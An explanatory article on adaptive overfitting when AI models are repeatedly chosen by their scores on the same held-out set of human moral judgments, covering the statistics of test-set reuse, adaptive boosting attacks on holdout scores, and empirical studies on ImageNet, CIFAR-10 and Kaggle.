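# Adaptive overfitting when AI models are repeatedly selected on the same held-out moral judgments

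## How can a set of moral judgments leak if no model is trained on it?

Adaptive overfitting is a problem that arises when developers test machine-learning models on the same data too often. A developer scores a model on data that was not used to train it, changes the model in response to the score, and scores it again on the same data. After enough rounds, the score can overstate how well the model would do on new data. Computer scientists have studied the problem mostly on tests with clear right answers, such as labelled photographs. It can arise in the same way when the test consists of human moral judgments and the developer wants a model whose moral verdicts match those of thoughtful people.

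### What goes into the set

A typical item is a short case with a human verdict. For example, a nurse has promised a dying man not to tell his daughter about his debts, and the daughter asks her about them directly. May the nurse lie? The developer asks the model the same question and records whether its answer matches the human one. The share of matches is the model's agreement with the set.

For testing a model, a considered moral judgment is a moral verdict on a case, given with adequate information and reflection and without haste, pressure or self-interest. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "considered judgments" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion", and he wanted moral inquiry to start from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* condenses his conditions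 into ability, opportunity and desire: the person knows the relevant facts, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) recounts that his earlier writings, of 1950 and 1951, required the judge to be competent too, which covered roughly any adult of intellectual integrity with a basic education.

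Rechnitzer and Schmidt call these conditions a weak filter, because they screen out obvious sources of error but give no positive reason to think that the judgments that pass are true. Rawls described even our firmest convictions as "provisional fixed points", open to revision. If a developer builds a fixed test from 200 of these convictions, some of them may be wrong.

Developers test models against human moral judgments because ethics, unlike arithmetic, has no agreed answer key. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that no one can convincingly derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, finds developers of large language models in much the same position. In his account, they have aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty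 without basing those aims on a formally justified moral framework. They repeatedly elicit behaviour from a model, criticise it and update the model, often under a written list of principles. Considered judgments give them an external check on that process.

A set of moral judgments can show how a model will handle new cases only if the developer keeps the set out of training. A model trained on 200 verdicts can memorise them, and its perfect score would give no hint of how it would handle case 201. A moral holdout set is a fixed collection of cases with considered moral judgments that the developer uses only for scoring. Its 200 cases stand in for a much wider range of cases and judgments, called the target population, and the developer cares about agreement across that wider range.

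### Training, validation and test data

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting data into a training part and a test part the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. In practice, most developers split it into three parts. The model learns from the training set, as the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit that data. Developers use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings. At the end, they use the test set to score the version they have already chosen.

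Validation and test sets are both held out of training, but developers are meant to use only validation scores to choose between models. A set labelled "test" becomes a validation set once developers use its scores to choose which model to keep. For this reason, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, advise anyone who runs a series of benchmark rounds to keep several test sets and treat each one as a validation set after its round.

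A test score can be trusted when the developer finished the model without any contact with the 200 test judgments, because luck in sampling then doesn't systematically raise or lower the score. Suppose such a model would agree with 80% of the judgments in the target population. On these 200 it might score 77% or 84%, depending on which cases were sampled. If the developer repeatedly drew new samples of 200, the model's scores would average 80%, so statisticians call any one of them an unbiased estimate.

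The typical size of the miss is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true agreement and n is the number of judgments. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. As Zhang and colleagues note, an estimate twice as precise takes four times as many cases. The developer would need 1,600 judgments to bring the standard error in this example down to one point.

All of this assumes that the 200 cases are a fair sample of the target population and that the model does not depend on them. The selection loop violates the second assumption because it uses those cases to choose the model.

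### One turn of the loop

Suppose the developer writes three revisions of an existing model, A, B and C, before scoring any of them. Each revision handles some kinds of case better than the old model and other kinds worse, and the changes happen to cancel out, so that all three would agree with 80% of judgments in the target population. The developer does not know this. The developer sees only the scores on the 200 judgments:

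| Revision | Matches out of 200 | Score | True agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 156 | 78% | 80% |
| B | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 166 | 83% | 80% |

These scores are unsurprising, since a model with a true agreement rate of 80% will score 83% or better on 200 cases about one time in six. But C has the highest score, so the developer keeps it and drops the others.

By construction, C's lead doesn't reflect any general merit. Perhaps C is stricter than B about promises, which helps on some promise cases and hurts on just as many others in the wider population, but this set of 200 happens to contain six more of the cases where strictness helps. The developer has then mistaken a chance feature of the sample for moral improvement.

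C becomes the parent of the next round. Revisions D, E and F inherit its strictness about promises, and any of them that leaves most of C's answers alone will also keep most of C's lucky matches. The second round therefore starts from a model that scores 83% on the set but would score about 80% anywhere else. Choosing the best of D, E and F favours whichever of them suits some further quirk of the same 200 cases. Checking C again on those cases doesn't help, because it will score 83% again, apart from any randomness in its answers.

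No model trained on the set at any point in this story. The information travelled through the developer's choice.

A, B and C all existed before any of them was scored, so each of the three scores, taken alone, was an unbiased estimate. The 83% that the developer carries forward is no longer unbiased, because it is the highest of the three, and the highest score tends to belong to a model that got lucky. The problem is worse for D, which the developer built on top of C because C did well on these cases. The set had therefore influenced D before anyone scored it.

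Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two problems. The first is multiple testing. A developer who scores 20 models on the same test may be unable to rule out that at least one of them received a misleading score. The second is that the developer designed the later model after seeing how the earlier one did. Once that has happened, they write, the set "can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense." *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another machine-learning textbook, describes the arrangement as a closed feedback loop between practitioner and test set. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the only safe approach known until then was to collect a fresh holdout set each time a choice depended on earlier results. Under that rule, the developer in the example would need new judgments before scoring D.

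### The overfitting gap

The overfitting gap is a model's score on the reused holdout set minus its expected score on the target population. C's gap is three points. Unselected models also have gaps (A's is minus two), but these average out to zero over many models. The average gap is above zero among models selected for scoring well on the set.

Adaptive overfitting is the part of a gain on the holdout set that comes from choosing models based on earlier scores on that set and does not carry over to fresh cases. It can occur alongside real progress. Suppose the starting model scores 80% on the holdout set and would also agree with 80% of fresh judgments. Ten rounds later, its descendant scores 88% but would agree with only 84% of fresh judgments. Half of the eight-point gain is real and half is overfitting, but a developer who sees only the holdout scores cannot tell this.

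How wide the gap can grow depends on the size of the set and the number of rounds. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) concludes only that such adaptive behaviour can "in principle" and "to different extents" open a gap between test error and error on the full distribution.

### Routes from the set to the model

A query is one use of the holdout set to score a model, and feedback is whatever the developer learns from it. Feedback can be as little as an accept or reject. A full score on 200 judgments gives more information, since it can take 201 different values. A list of the cases the model got wrong gives still more. If the questions are yes-or-no, the developer can use that list and the model's answers to work out the human verdicts.

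The most obvious way feedback affects development is through the choice of a checkpoint. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and may naturally score every copy on the moral set and release the best. This is the same selection as in the example of A, B and C, with candidates that differ only in length of training. Deciding when to stop revising has much the same effect, because a developer who stops when the score peaks has probably chosen a moment when luck raised the score.

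Moral judgments can also leak, less obviously, through written principles. Some developers train a model to criticise and revise its own answers under a document they call a constitution. Suppose one draft tells the model to avoid deception, another tells it to avoid deception except to prevent serious harm, and the models trained on them score 79% and 82% on the 200 held-out cases. The developer keeps the second wording, which may well be the better principle but may also just happen to suit those cases. If it does just happen to suit them, the developer may still pass it on to every later model trained under the document, which can stay in use after the original model is replaced.

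Training data can also come to reflect the held-out judgments without containing any of them, if a developer repeatedly uses the holdout score to decide which data to keep. Suppose the developer adds 5,000 examples about medical consent, sees the moral score rise, and keeps them. The next batch, about loyalty to friends, lowers the score, so the developer discards it. The same thing can happen when the choices are automated. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that automated searches over a model's settings use past trials to develop models, just as human analysts do.

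The judgments can also leak through memory, which no query log will show. Someone on the team read through C's failures in March and remembers that several involved white lies. In June that person drafts guidance for annotators and gives white lies their own page. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) calls the influence of earlier test results on later modelling choices inevitable. It adds that the number of times developers have used a set matters less on its own than people assume, because how they used it matters too. For example, scores that nobody acts on don't affect the next model.

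### Two faults that look similar

In ordinary overfitting, a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In the extreme case, it memorises the training examples. Developers can detect this with a fresh holdout set, where the model might score 70%, for example, after scoring 99% on the training cases. Adaptive overfitting is harder to detect because it makes the holdout set itself less reliable.

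Contamination is the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen when someone posts the moral set on a public website and a developer collects text from the web to train the next model, which then learns the verdicts. The defences are keeping the test items secret and searching the training data for them. Neither would have helped against the selection loop, which could have run even with the 200 cases stored on a locked server and absent from the training data.

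Usage of these terms is not settled. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss both faults under the heading of contamination in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. They observe that as researchers work to improve on a popular benchmark, they come to favour techniques that suit that benchmark in particular, and they liken the result to overusing a validation set, "effectively contaminating the benchmark". That describes the harm fairly, but the two faults call for different remedies, so it is worth keeping separate words for them.

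The developer who remembers the white lies might write a training example that retells one of the test cases with the names changed, which would be contamination by paraphrase. If the example conveyed only the general lesson, it would be adaptive overfitting. Cases between these two are a judgment call.

The two faults are also hard to tell apart by their effects, since both make a model do worse on fresh cases than on the old set. Bean and colleagues report that models score significantly lower on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and they think contamination is the likely cause. They may well be right, but years of choosing models by their GSM8K scores could produce the same kind of drop, so we can't tell from the drop alone which of the two happened.

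## How far can the score rise without any real improvement?

In simple cases we can calculate how much selection adds to a score when no model gets better. How fast this false gain grows with the number of models depends on whether the developer settled on all of them before seeing any scores or built some in response to earlier scores.

### The best of a fixed batch

Suppose a developer prepares k models, scores each of them once on the same n judgments and keeps the highest scorer. As with revisions A, B and C, every model truly agrees with the same share p of judgments in the target population, so the differences between their scores are pure luck. The errors in the scores roughly follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). Since the developer keeps the model with the largest error, the expected false gain is about

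√(p(1 − p)/n) × m(k),

where m(k) is the expected value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Its value is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Suppose 100 equally good models, each with a true agreement of 80%, are scored on the same 500 judgments. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best score should be about 2.5 standard errors too high, or 4.5 points. The developer would see a score of 84.5% and could expect 80% on fresh cases. These figures come from textbook statistics, not an experiment. The same formula gives 2.4 points for the best of three models on 200 judgments, so revision C's three-point gap was only slightly larger than the gain expected by chance.

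No simple formula gives m(k) exactly, but it is never more than √(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. To prove this, let M be the largest of the draws Z₁ to Zₖ, and let λ be any positive number. Then e^(λM) is one of the k terms e^(λZᵢ), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has an average of e^(λ²/2), so the average of e^(λM) is at most k × e^(λ²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e^(λm(k)) is no larger than the average of e^(λM). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives m(k) ≤ (ln k)/λ + λ/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). For 100 models the limit is 3.03, compared with a true value of 2.51.

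The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so in the example with 500 judgments, going from 100 models to 10,000 raises the expected false gain only from 4.5 points to 6.9. *The Benchmark Lottery* compares having more access to a test set than one's rivals to buying more lottery tickets. The comparison fits a fixed batch, where each extra model adds to the expected false gain, but by less than the one before.

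No method of estimating the scores can entirely remove this kind of error. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that any method of reporting the best performance among k models from n held-out judgments must, in the worst case, be off by at least a constant times √((log k)/n), even if the developer chose all k models in advance.

So far we have assumed that the models are equally good, which is the least favourable case for selection. Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true agreement of the 100 models varies with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the standard error. By the same kind of calculation, the winner would score about 6.3 points above the average model, and half of that lead would be real. Choosing by score would still be worthwhile, but the score would overstate the improvement.

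### Models that make the same mistakes

The figure of 4.5 points also depends on errors being independent, but those of successive revisions of one model are not, because the revisions give the same answer to most cases. A sample that happens to contain many cases that suit one revision usually suits the others too.

To correct for this, split each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance and the model's own part for the remaining 1 − ρ. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it has no effect on which model wins. Selection can exploit only the models' own parts, which have a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. The expected false gain shrinks by that factor:

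√(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p)/n) × m(k).

With a correlation of 0.9, the factor is √0.1, or about 0.32, which reduces the 4.5 points to 1.4. A correlation that high is plausible. For two models that each agree with 80% of judgments, it means that exactly one is right on about 3% of cases, or 16 out of 500. A small change to a prompt or a training run could easily alter fewer answers than that.

Blum and Hardt saw strong correlation of this sort in a real machine-learning competition on the website Kaggle, where entrants predicted the quality of photographs. They randomly split the withheld data in half 20 times and compared the scores of the 50 leading entries on the two halves. In each split, most of the 50 did better on the same half. Blum and Hardt conclude that the leading entries used related models, which failed on roughly the same items.

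Correlation does not make the scores themselves more accurate. In the example, the shared error still has a standard deviation of 1.7 points and could make all 100 models look better than they are. For models chosen in advance, that error averages zero over repeated samples. In a selection loop it may not, because D, E and F all inherit the lucky matches that led the developer to choose C. The correction therefore applies only within one batch of siblings, not across a whole line of descent.

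### A guarantee for models fixed in advance

An expected false gain tells the developer what happens on average. A developer may instead want assurance that none of the scores is badly wrong. Two standard results provide it. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one model's score on n judgments misses its true agreement by more than ε: the chance is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The union bound adds that the chance of at least one such miss among k models is no greater than the k separate chances added together. The total is at most

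2k × e^(−2ε²n).

Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²). *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) includes this formula in its description of a tool that shows developers how large a test set they need and when they have used it too many times for it to remain reliable.

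Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that the scores of 20 fixed models are all within 5 points of their true values. Here k is 20, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.05, and the formula gives about 1,340 judgments. The developer would need about 740 for one model and about 2,120 for 1,000 models. Getting all 20 scores within one point would take over 33,000 judgments, so narrowing the margin this much adds far more to the requirement than testing 1,000 models does.

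The guarantee is cautious because it holds whatever the true agreement is and however closely the models resemble each other, so it covers bad cases that the developer may not face. If 20 independent models each had a true agreement of 80%, the best score among them on 1,340 judgments would be expected to be only about 2 points too high.

The formula does not account for a model built in response to an earlier score. Hubis and colleagues warn that it no longer gives the stated protection in that case.

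### Turning coin flips into a good score

Blum and Hardt show how badly the protection can fail under a "boosting attack", which doesn't require the attacker to read any of the cases. They devised it to test their own scoring rule, the Ladder, which reports fewer scores.

If the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions are coin flips, no model can truly do better than 50%. The attacker submits 100 random answer lists for scoring, and each matches about 500 of the answers, give or take 16 or so. The attacker then flips every answer in the lists that scored below half, so a list that had matched 484 answers now matches 516. The lists now match about 513 answers on average, only 1.3 percentage points above chance.

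For the final submission, the attacker takes a majority vote among the 100 lists on each question. The vote turns many faint hints into a stronger one. On any one question, each list is right with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.4/√n, since the average distance of a random score from one half is 0.8 standard errors and the standard error here is 0.5/√n. Among k lists, the expected number of right votes exceeds half by 0.4k/√n, while chance moves that number up or down by about 0.5√k. Dividing the lead by the chance variation gives 0.8√(k/n). The majority is therefore right with a probability of about

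Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For 100 queries on 1,000 judgments, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. On fresh questions the same vote would be right half the time, because the scores revealed nothing about answers outside the set.

In the published version of the attack, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. This wastes half the queries and, by the same calculation, yields about 57%. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* gives a more efficient version, in which every list gets a vote weighted by how far its score is from one half. That should yield about 62%.

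Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the published score. The final submission got well over half of those 4,000 right but did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

The attacker could have prepared all 100 random lists before seeing any score, so only the final vote depended on the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, stress that a single round of adaptivity can cause this much overfitting. In their example, an analyst has n samples, each with d measurements that are pure noise, and checks whether each measurement averages above or below zero in the sample. The analyst then builds a model that counts the first kind positively and the second kind negatively. The true performance of any such model is zero, but on the sample this one achieves an average of √(2/π)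 × √(d/n), or about 0.8 × √(d/n). This is the same expression as in the attack, with measurements in place of queries, because both methods combine many small chance deviations so that they add up instead of cancelling out.

### Two rates of growth

Keeping the best of the random lists would have gained much less. The table compares the two approaches on 1,000 coin-flip judgments, using figures calculated from the formulas above. The true agreement is 50% throughout.

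| Queries | Expected score of the best single list | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

With ten queries, an attacker gains about as much by picking the highest-scoring model as by voting. With 1,000, voting gains nearly six times as much. If k is the number of queries and n is the number of held-out judgments, the error grows in proportion to √((log k)/n) for models fixed in advance and √(k/n) in the adaptive worst case. *The advantages of multiple classes* calls this difference "an exponential loss in k". Doubling the error takes four times as many queries in the adaptive worst case, whereas a developer who started with 100 models fixed in advance would need about 100 million.

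*Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains the difference by counting the models that a developer might have built. The developer builds the first model before seeing any scores. Its score on 1,000 judgments can take 1,001 values, and the developer might build a different second model in response to each. Each second model can also receive 1,001 scores, so there are about a million possible third models. After k rounds, the count can approach 1,001^k.

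The developer builds only one model per round, but which one depends on the data, so a guarantee has to cover every branch of this tree. The tree as a whole depends only on how the developer would react to each possible score, so it is in effect fixed in advance and the union bound applies to it. The logarithm in the fixed rate then becomes the logarithm of the number of models in the tree, which is about k × ln n instead of ln k. No developer can therefore push the error much beyond √(k/n), because the textbook's upper limit is larger only by a factor of about √(log n).

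This argument is not very reassuring in practice because it requires so many judgments. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that 20 adaptively built models all score within 5 points of their true scores takes about 43,500 judgments, compared with 1,340 for 20 models fixed in advance.

An attacker who can set the answer to each case separately can reach a perfect score. On a set of 200 yes-or-no judgments, the attacker submits any list of answers, then changes one at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls. About 200 queries reveal every correct answer. *The advantages of multiple classes* notes that the best known strategies need fewer queries, on the order of n/log n for n judgments, a result that goes back to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi in 1963.

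### How close could a developer come by accident?

A developer of a moral model starts with one that does much better than coin flips. *The advantages of multiple classes* suggests extending the theory to such models by letting n be the number of hard cases only. Suppose a model is right on 300 clear cases out of 500 and guesses on the other 200, so its true agreement is 80%. Someone who knew which cases were hard could run the majority-vote attack on those alone. With 100 queries, the formula gives about 71% agreement on the hard cases and 88.5% overall, while agreement on fresh cases stays at 80%. Just keeping the best of 100 such models would raise the score by about 3.5 points.

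Ordinary selection can inflate the score in a similar way without anyone intending an attack, even when the revisions have no merit. Suppose each revision of this model reverses its answers to 16 of the hard cases, picked at random, and the developer keeps the revision whenever the score goes up. The first round gains about one and a half cases on average. Later rounds gain less, because the model has more lucky matches to lose. By a rough calculation, the false gain after 100 rounds is around 7 points, not far short of the gain from the deliberate attack.

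Both calculations assume that answers to hard cases can change independently, but real revisions rarely allow that. A developer who makes a model stricter about promises changes its answers across all the promise cases, and can't keep only the changes that happen to match the held-out judgments. With 200 hard cases, there may be only a few dozen tendencies like this to adjust, so the score can rise much less by luck. Developers also tend to make revisions they have some reason to think are better, and they reject revisions that fail in other ways. An automated search that tries thousands of small variations is less constrained in these ways, so I expect it to come closer to the worst case than a team of people writing guidelines.

 

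In *The advantages of multiple classes*, the best deliberate attack on the standard image benchmark ImageNet gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries on 50,000 images, even though it used an existing model's predictions to narrow down the likely labels. According to the paper, a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident. The rate √(k/n) is what a deliberate or extremely efficient exploiter can reach. It would be a poor forecast for ordinary development, since *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than 100 Kaggle competitions.

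## Does repeated reuse of a test set cause overfitting in practice?

Repeated reuse of a test set does cause overfitting, but on most of the benchmarks researchers have checked, the effect is small and far below the worst case. None of those benchmarks tests moral judgment. Most consist of photographs, sentences or business records with agreed labels, and in most cases people did the searching for better models.

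### Choosing settings by the test score

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The study deliberately tuned hyperparameters on the test set, which machine-learning textbooks forbid, and measured the result. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's internal numbers. The study also counted the random seed, which determines the numbers a network starts from, as a hyperparameter. Developers are supposed to choose these settings by validation score, but for some well-known systems, including the language model RoBERTa, they chose them on the same data they used to report results.

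In each run, Fregonara and colleagues randomly split a dataset into training, validation and test data. They trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings, then selected the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. They did 30 runs for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

The validation winner's test score is fair because the test data played no part in choosing that winner. The two winners are chosen the same way, but on different data, so if the validation and test sets are about the same size, both winners should do about equally well on fresh data. The difference between their test scores is then roughly the test winner's overfitting gap. For three of the benchmarks, the table gives the range of average gaps across the eight designs, in percentage points. The third column gives the standard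 deviation of a validation winner's test score across runs.

| Benchmark | Average gap | Run-to-run variation | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simple signals based on handwritten digits) | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.5 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 48% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 13% |

The gap was statistically significant for every design on every benchmark. On MNIST-1D and MRPC, it became significant after about three combinations of settings. But nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs had no gap, almost always because the same model scored best on both sets, so the developer would have gained nothing by looking at the test scores.

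Fregonara and colleagues also tried the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 separate images that other researchers had collected to imitate the benchmark. The two kinds of winner scored within run-to-run noise of each other, so the test winners' small advantage did not carry over to these images.

Tuning every design on the test set hardly changed the rankings. The order of the eight designs stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks. On MRPC and on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, two adjacent designs swapped places. The top design stayed first on all five. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively benign if everyone does it, and that researchers should openly admit it.

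Comparing the gap with run-to-run variation makes it look slightly more harmless than it is. Noise can raise or lower a score, but choosing models by test score never lowers it. A one-point bias would mislead a developer looking for one-point improvements, however noisy the individual runs are.

The stable rankings also depend on each design having had the same 30 tries. On MRPC, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. RoBERTa scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, so it would have overtaken DeBERTa if it alone had been tuned that way. A selection loop creates the same kind of unequal comparison, because the developer compares a tenth revision that follows nine rounds of selection for holdout performance with a starting model that has had none.

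The 30 combinations were random and none depended on an earlier score, so each search was a fixed batch, the case in which false gains grow most slowly. Fregonara and colleagues say that manual tuning, or automated methods that learn from earlier trials, could produce larger gaps. They also measured one search at a time, whereas many research groups use a public benchmark to make choices over many years.

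### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after the originals had been used intensively for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, they picked 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

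Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%, and the drops on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3 to 15 points. Adaptive overfitting could produce drops like these, but so could harder images. Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old kind of image) + (true accuracy on the old kind − true accuracy on the new kind) + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score).

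The first bracket is the overfitting gap, the second is the change in difficulty, and the third is sampling luck in the new set. With 10,000 images, sampling luck amounts to about one point either way, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

Comparing many models can help separate overfitting from the difficulty of the new images, which a single model's drop in accuracy can't do. The newest and highest-scoring models generally lost the least, even though they came after the most rounds of tuning on the old test set. If overfitting had caused the drops, those models should have lost the most. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the order of the models barely changed.

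Recht and colleagues also showed that small differences in how people pick images can change scores a lot, even when the amount of overfitting stays the same. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed in how often online workers had selected each image as an example of its class. In the hardest version, where 73% of workers on average had selected an image, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. It was 3.2 points lower in the version with 85%, and 2.1 points higher in the version with 93%.

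A harder test can produce a slope above 1 by itself, so such a slope does not rule out overfitting. Recht and colleagues offer a simple illustrative model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. A classifier's accuracy can be converted to a point on the standard normal curve (95% becomes 1.64, because 95% of the area under the curve lies below 1.64). If the difficulties are equally spread out in both tests, the harder test lowers every classifier by the same distance on this scale.

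On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.48 lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 88%, which matches the drop for mid-ranked classifiers. At the same distance, one of the weaker classifiers should fall from 85.6% to 72%, and it fell to 73.1%. The best should fall from 98.4% to 95%, and it fell to 95.5%. By this rough calculation, harder images alone explain nearly the whole pattern, including the slope.

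Reuse might still have inflated all the models' test scores by about the same amount, which comparing the models would not reveal. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing it would probably require new data drawn at random from the same source as the old, without a separate round of collection.

The handwritten digits of MNIST come closer to that. The original test set had 60,000 digits, but the standard one has only 10,000, and the other 50,000 dropped out of use. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, restored them as a new test set. Because these digits came from the original test data, they were much less likely to differ in difficulty than newly gathered photographs. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Yadav and Bottou observed no overfitting. But MNIST is so easy that the best models miss only a few odd-looking digits, which leaves little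 room for luck to inflate a score.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of changed difficulty by randomly splitting one test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. During the competition they see only their public score. Kaggle reveals the private score at the end and uses it to decide the winner. Because the split is random, the two parts are equally hard apart from chance differences, so public score minus private score directly estimates the overfitting gap.

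*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Thirty-four of the competitions used plain accuracy, and in all but one of these the private score rose almost point for point with the public score. In the exception, the split between public and private test data was not properly random.

Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the study also looked at the top tenth of submissions. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the differences for this group were at most about one point. The leaders' public scores were too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases and too low in one on speech recognition.

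A finer statistical test found traces of overfitting. It measured how often a random division of the test set would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The differences were closest to what chance would produce among teams' first submissions and furthest from it among the top tenth. Adaptive overfitting would create this pattern, but groups of similar models could also distort the test. With over 100,000 test items, even a tiny difference is easy to detect.

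Individual contestants have overfitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which had nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. The team had said it was adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results showed a sharp peak that was missing from its private results.

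The organisers of the search-engine benchmark MS MARCO rescored its top public entry on private data, where it ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the measure (*MS MARCO*, 2021). The private data held only 45 searches, against 5,793 in the public set, so luck could account for much of the drop. The Higgs case is clearer evidence because the team described what it was doing.

### Why the effect is usually small

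*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* attributes the small effect to models' tendency to make the same mistakes. In pairwise comparisons of 66 ImageNet models, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images on average. If models of the same accuracy had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%, so choosing among them could not change the score on those images.

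For models fixed in advance, this similarity reduces the expected false gain by only about a third, according to the formula for a fixed batch. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement on 85% of images corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.6 between their errors.

The size of ImageNet matters more. With 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.19 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would be expected to score only 0.6 points too high. The same paper calculates that, even ignoring the similarity between models, a developer could test about 257,000 models fixed in advance and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

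Similarity between models could matter more when each model depends on earlier scores. The worst-case guarantee covers every model the developer might have built, depending on the scores, and if those models are alike, a much smaller number can represent them all. The paper proves that under one such condition, 10,000 adaptive queries would cause about as much overfitting as 100 would in the usual worst case. But nobody can check the condition by measuring the models, because most of them are never built, since the developer never sees the scores that would have led to them.

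The number of possible answers is another possible explanation. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but rules out only one of 1,000 labels on ImageNet. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* proves that, over the range that matters most in practice, the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. The proof assumes an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the answers.

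The paper's attack on ImageNet fits that result. It gained about 3 points using one query for every ten images, while the majority vote in the coin-flip example gained 10 points at the same ratio. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the ImageNet attack started from a model that was already right on about three-quarters of the images.

The protection from having many labels can weaken, since the attack worked best once an existing model had narrowed down the likely ones. With two candidates left per image, a problem with 1,000 labels becomes close to a binary one.

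A large number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because overfitting has also been mild on tests with only two labels, such as MRPC and the Kaggle contest Dogs vs. Cats. The contest drew over 1,200 submissions and was not among the competitions where public and private scores differed widely. Recht and colleagues also found no sign that models had overfitted more to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than to ImageNet, which has many more.

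They also mention the possibility that researchers as a group behave like Blum and Hardt's Ladder and respond only to clear improvements. They found little evidence for preferring that explanation to the idea that researchers try too narrow a range of models to overfit much. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder itself can overfit severely on small samples.

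### When software does the searching

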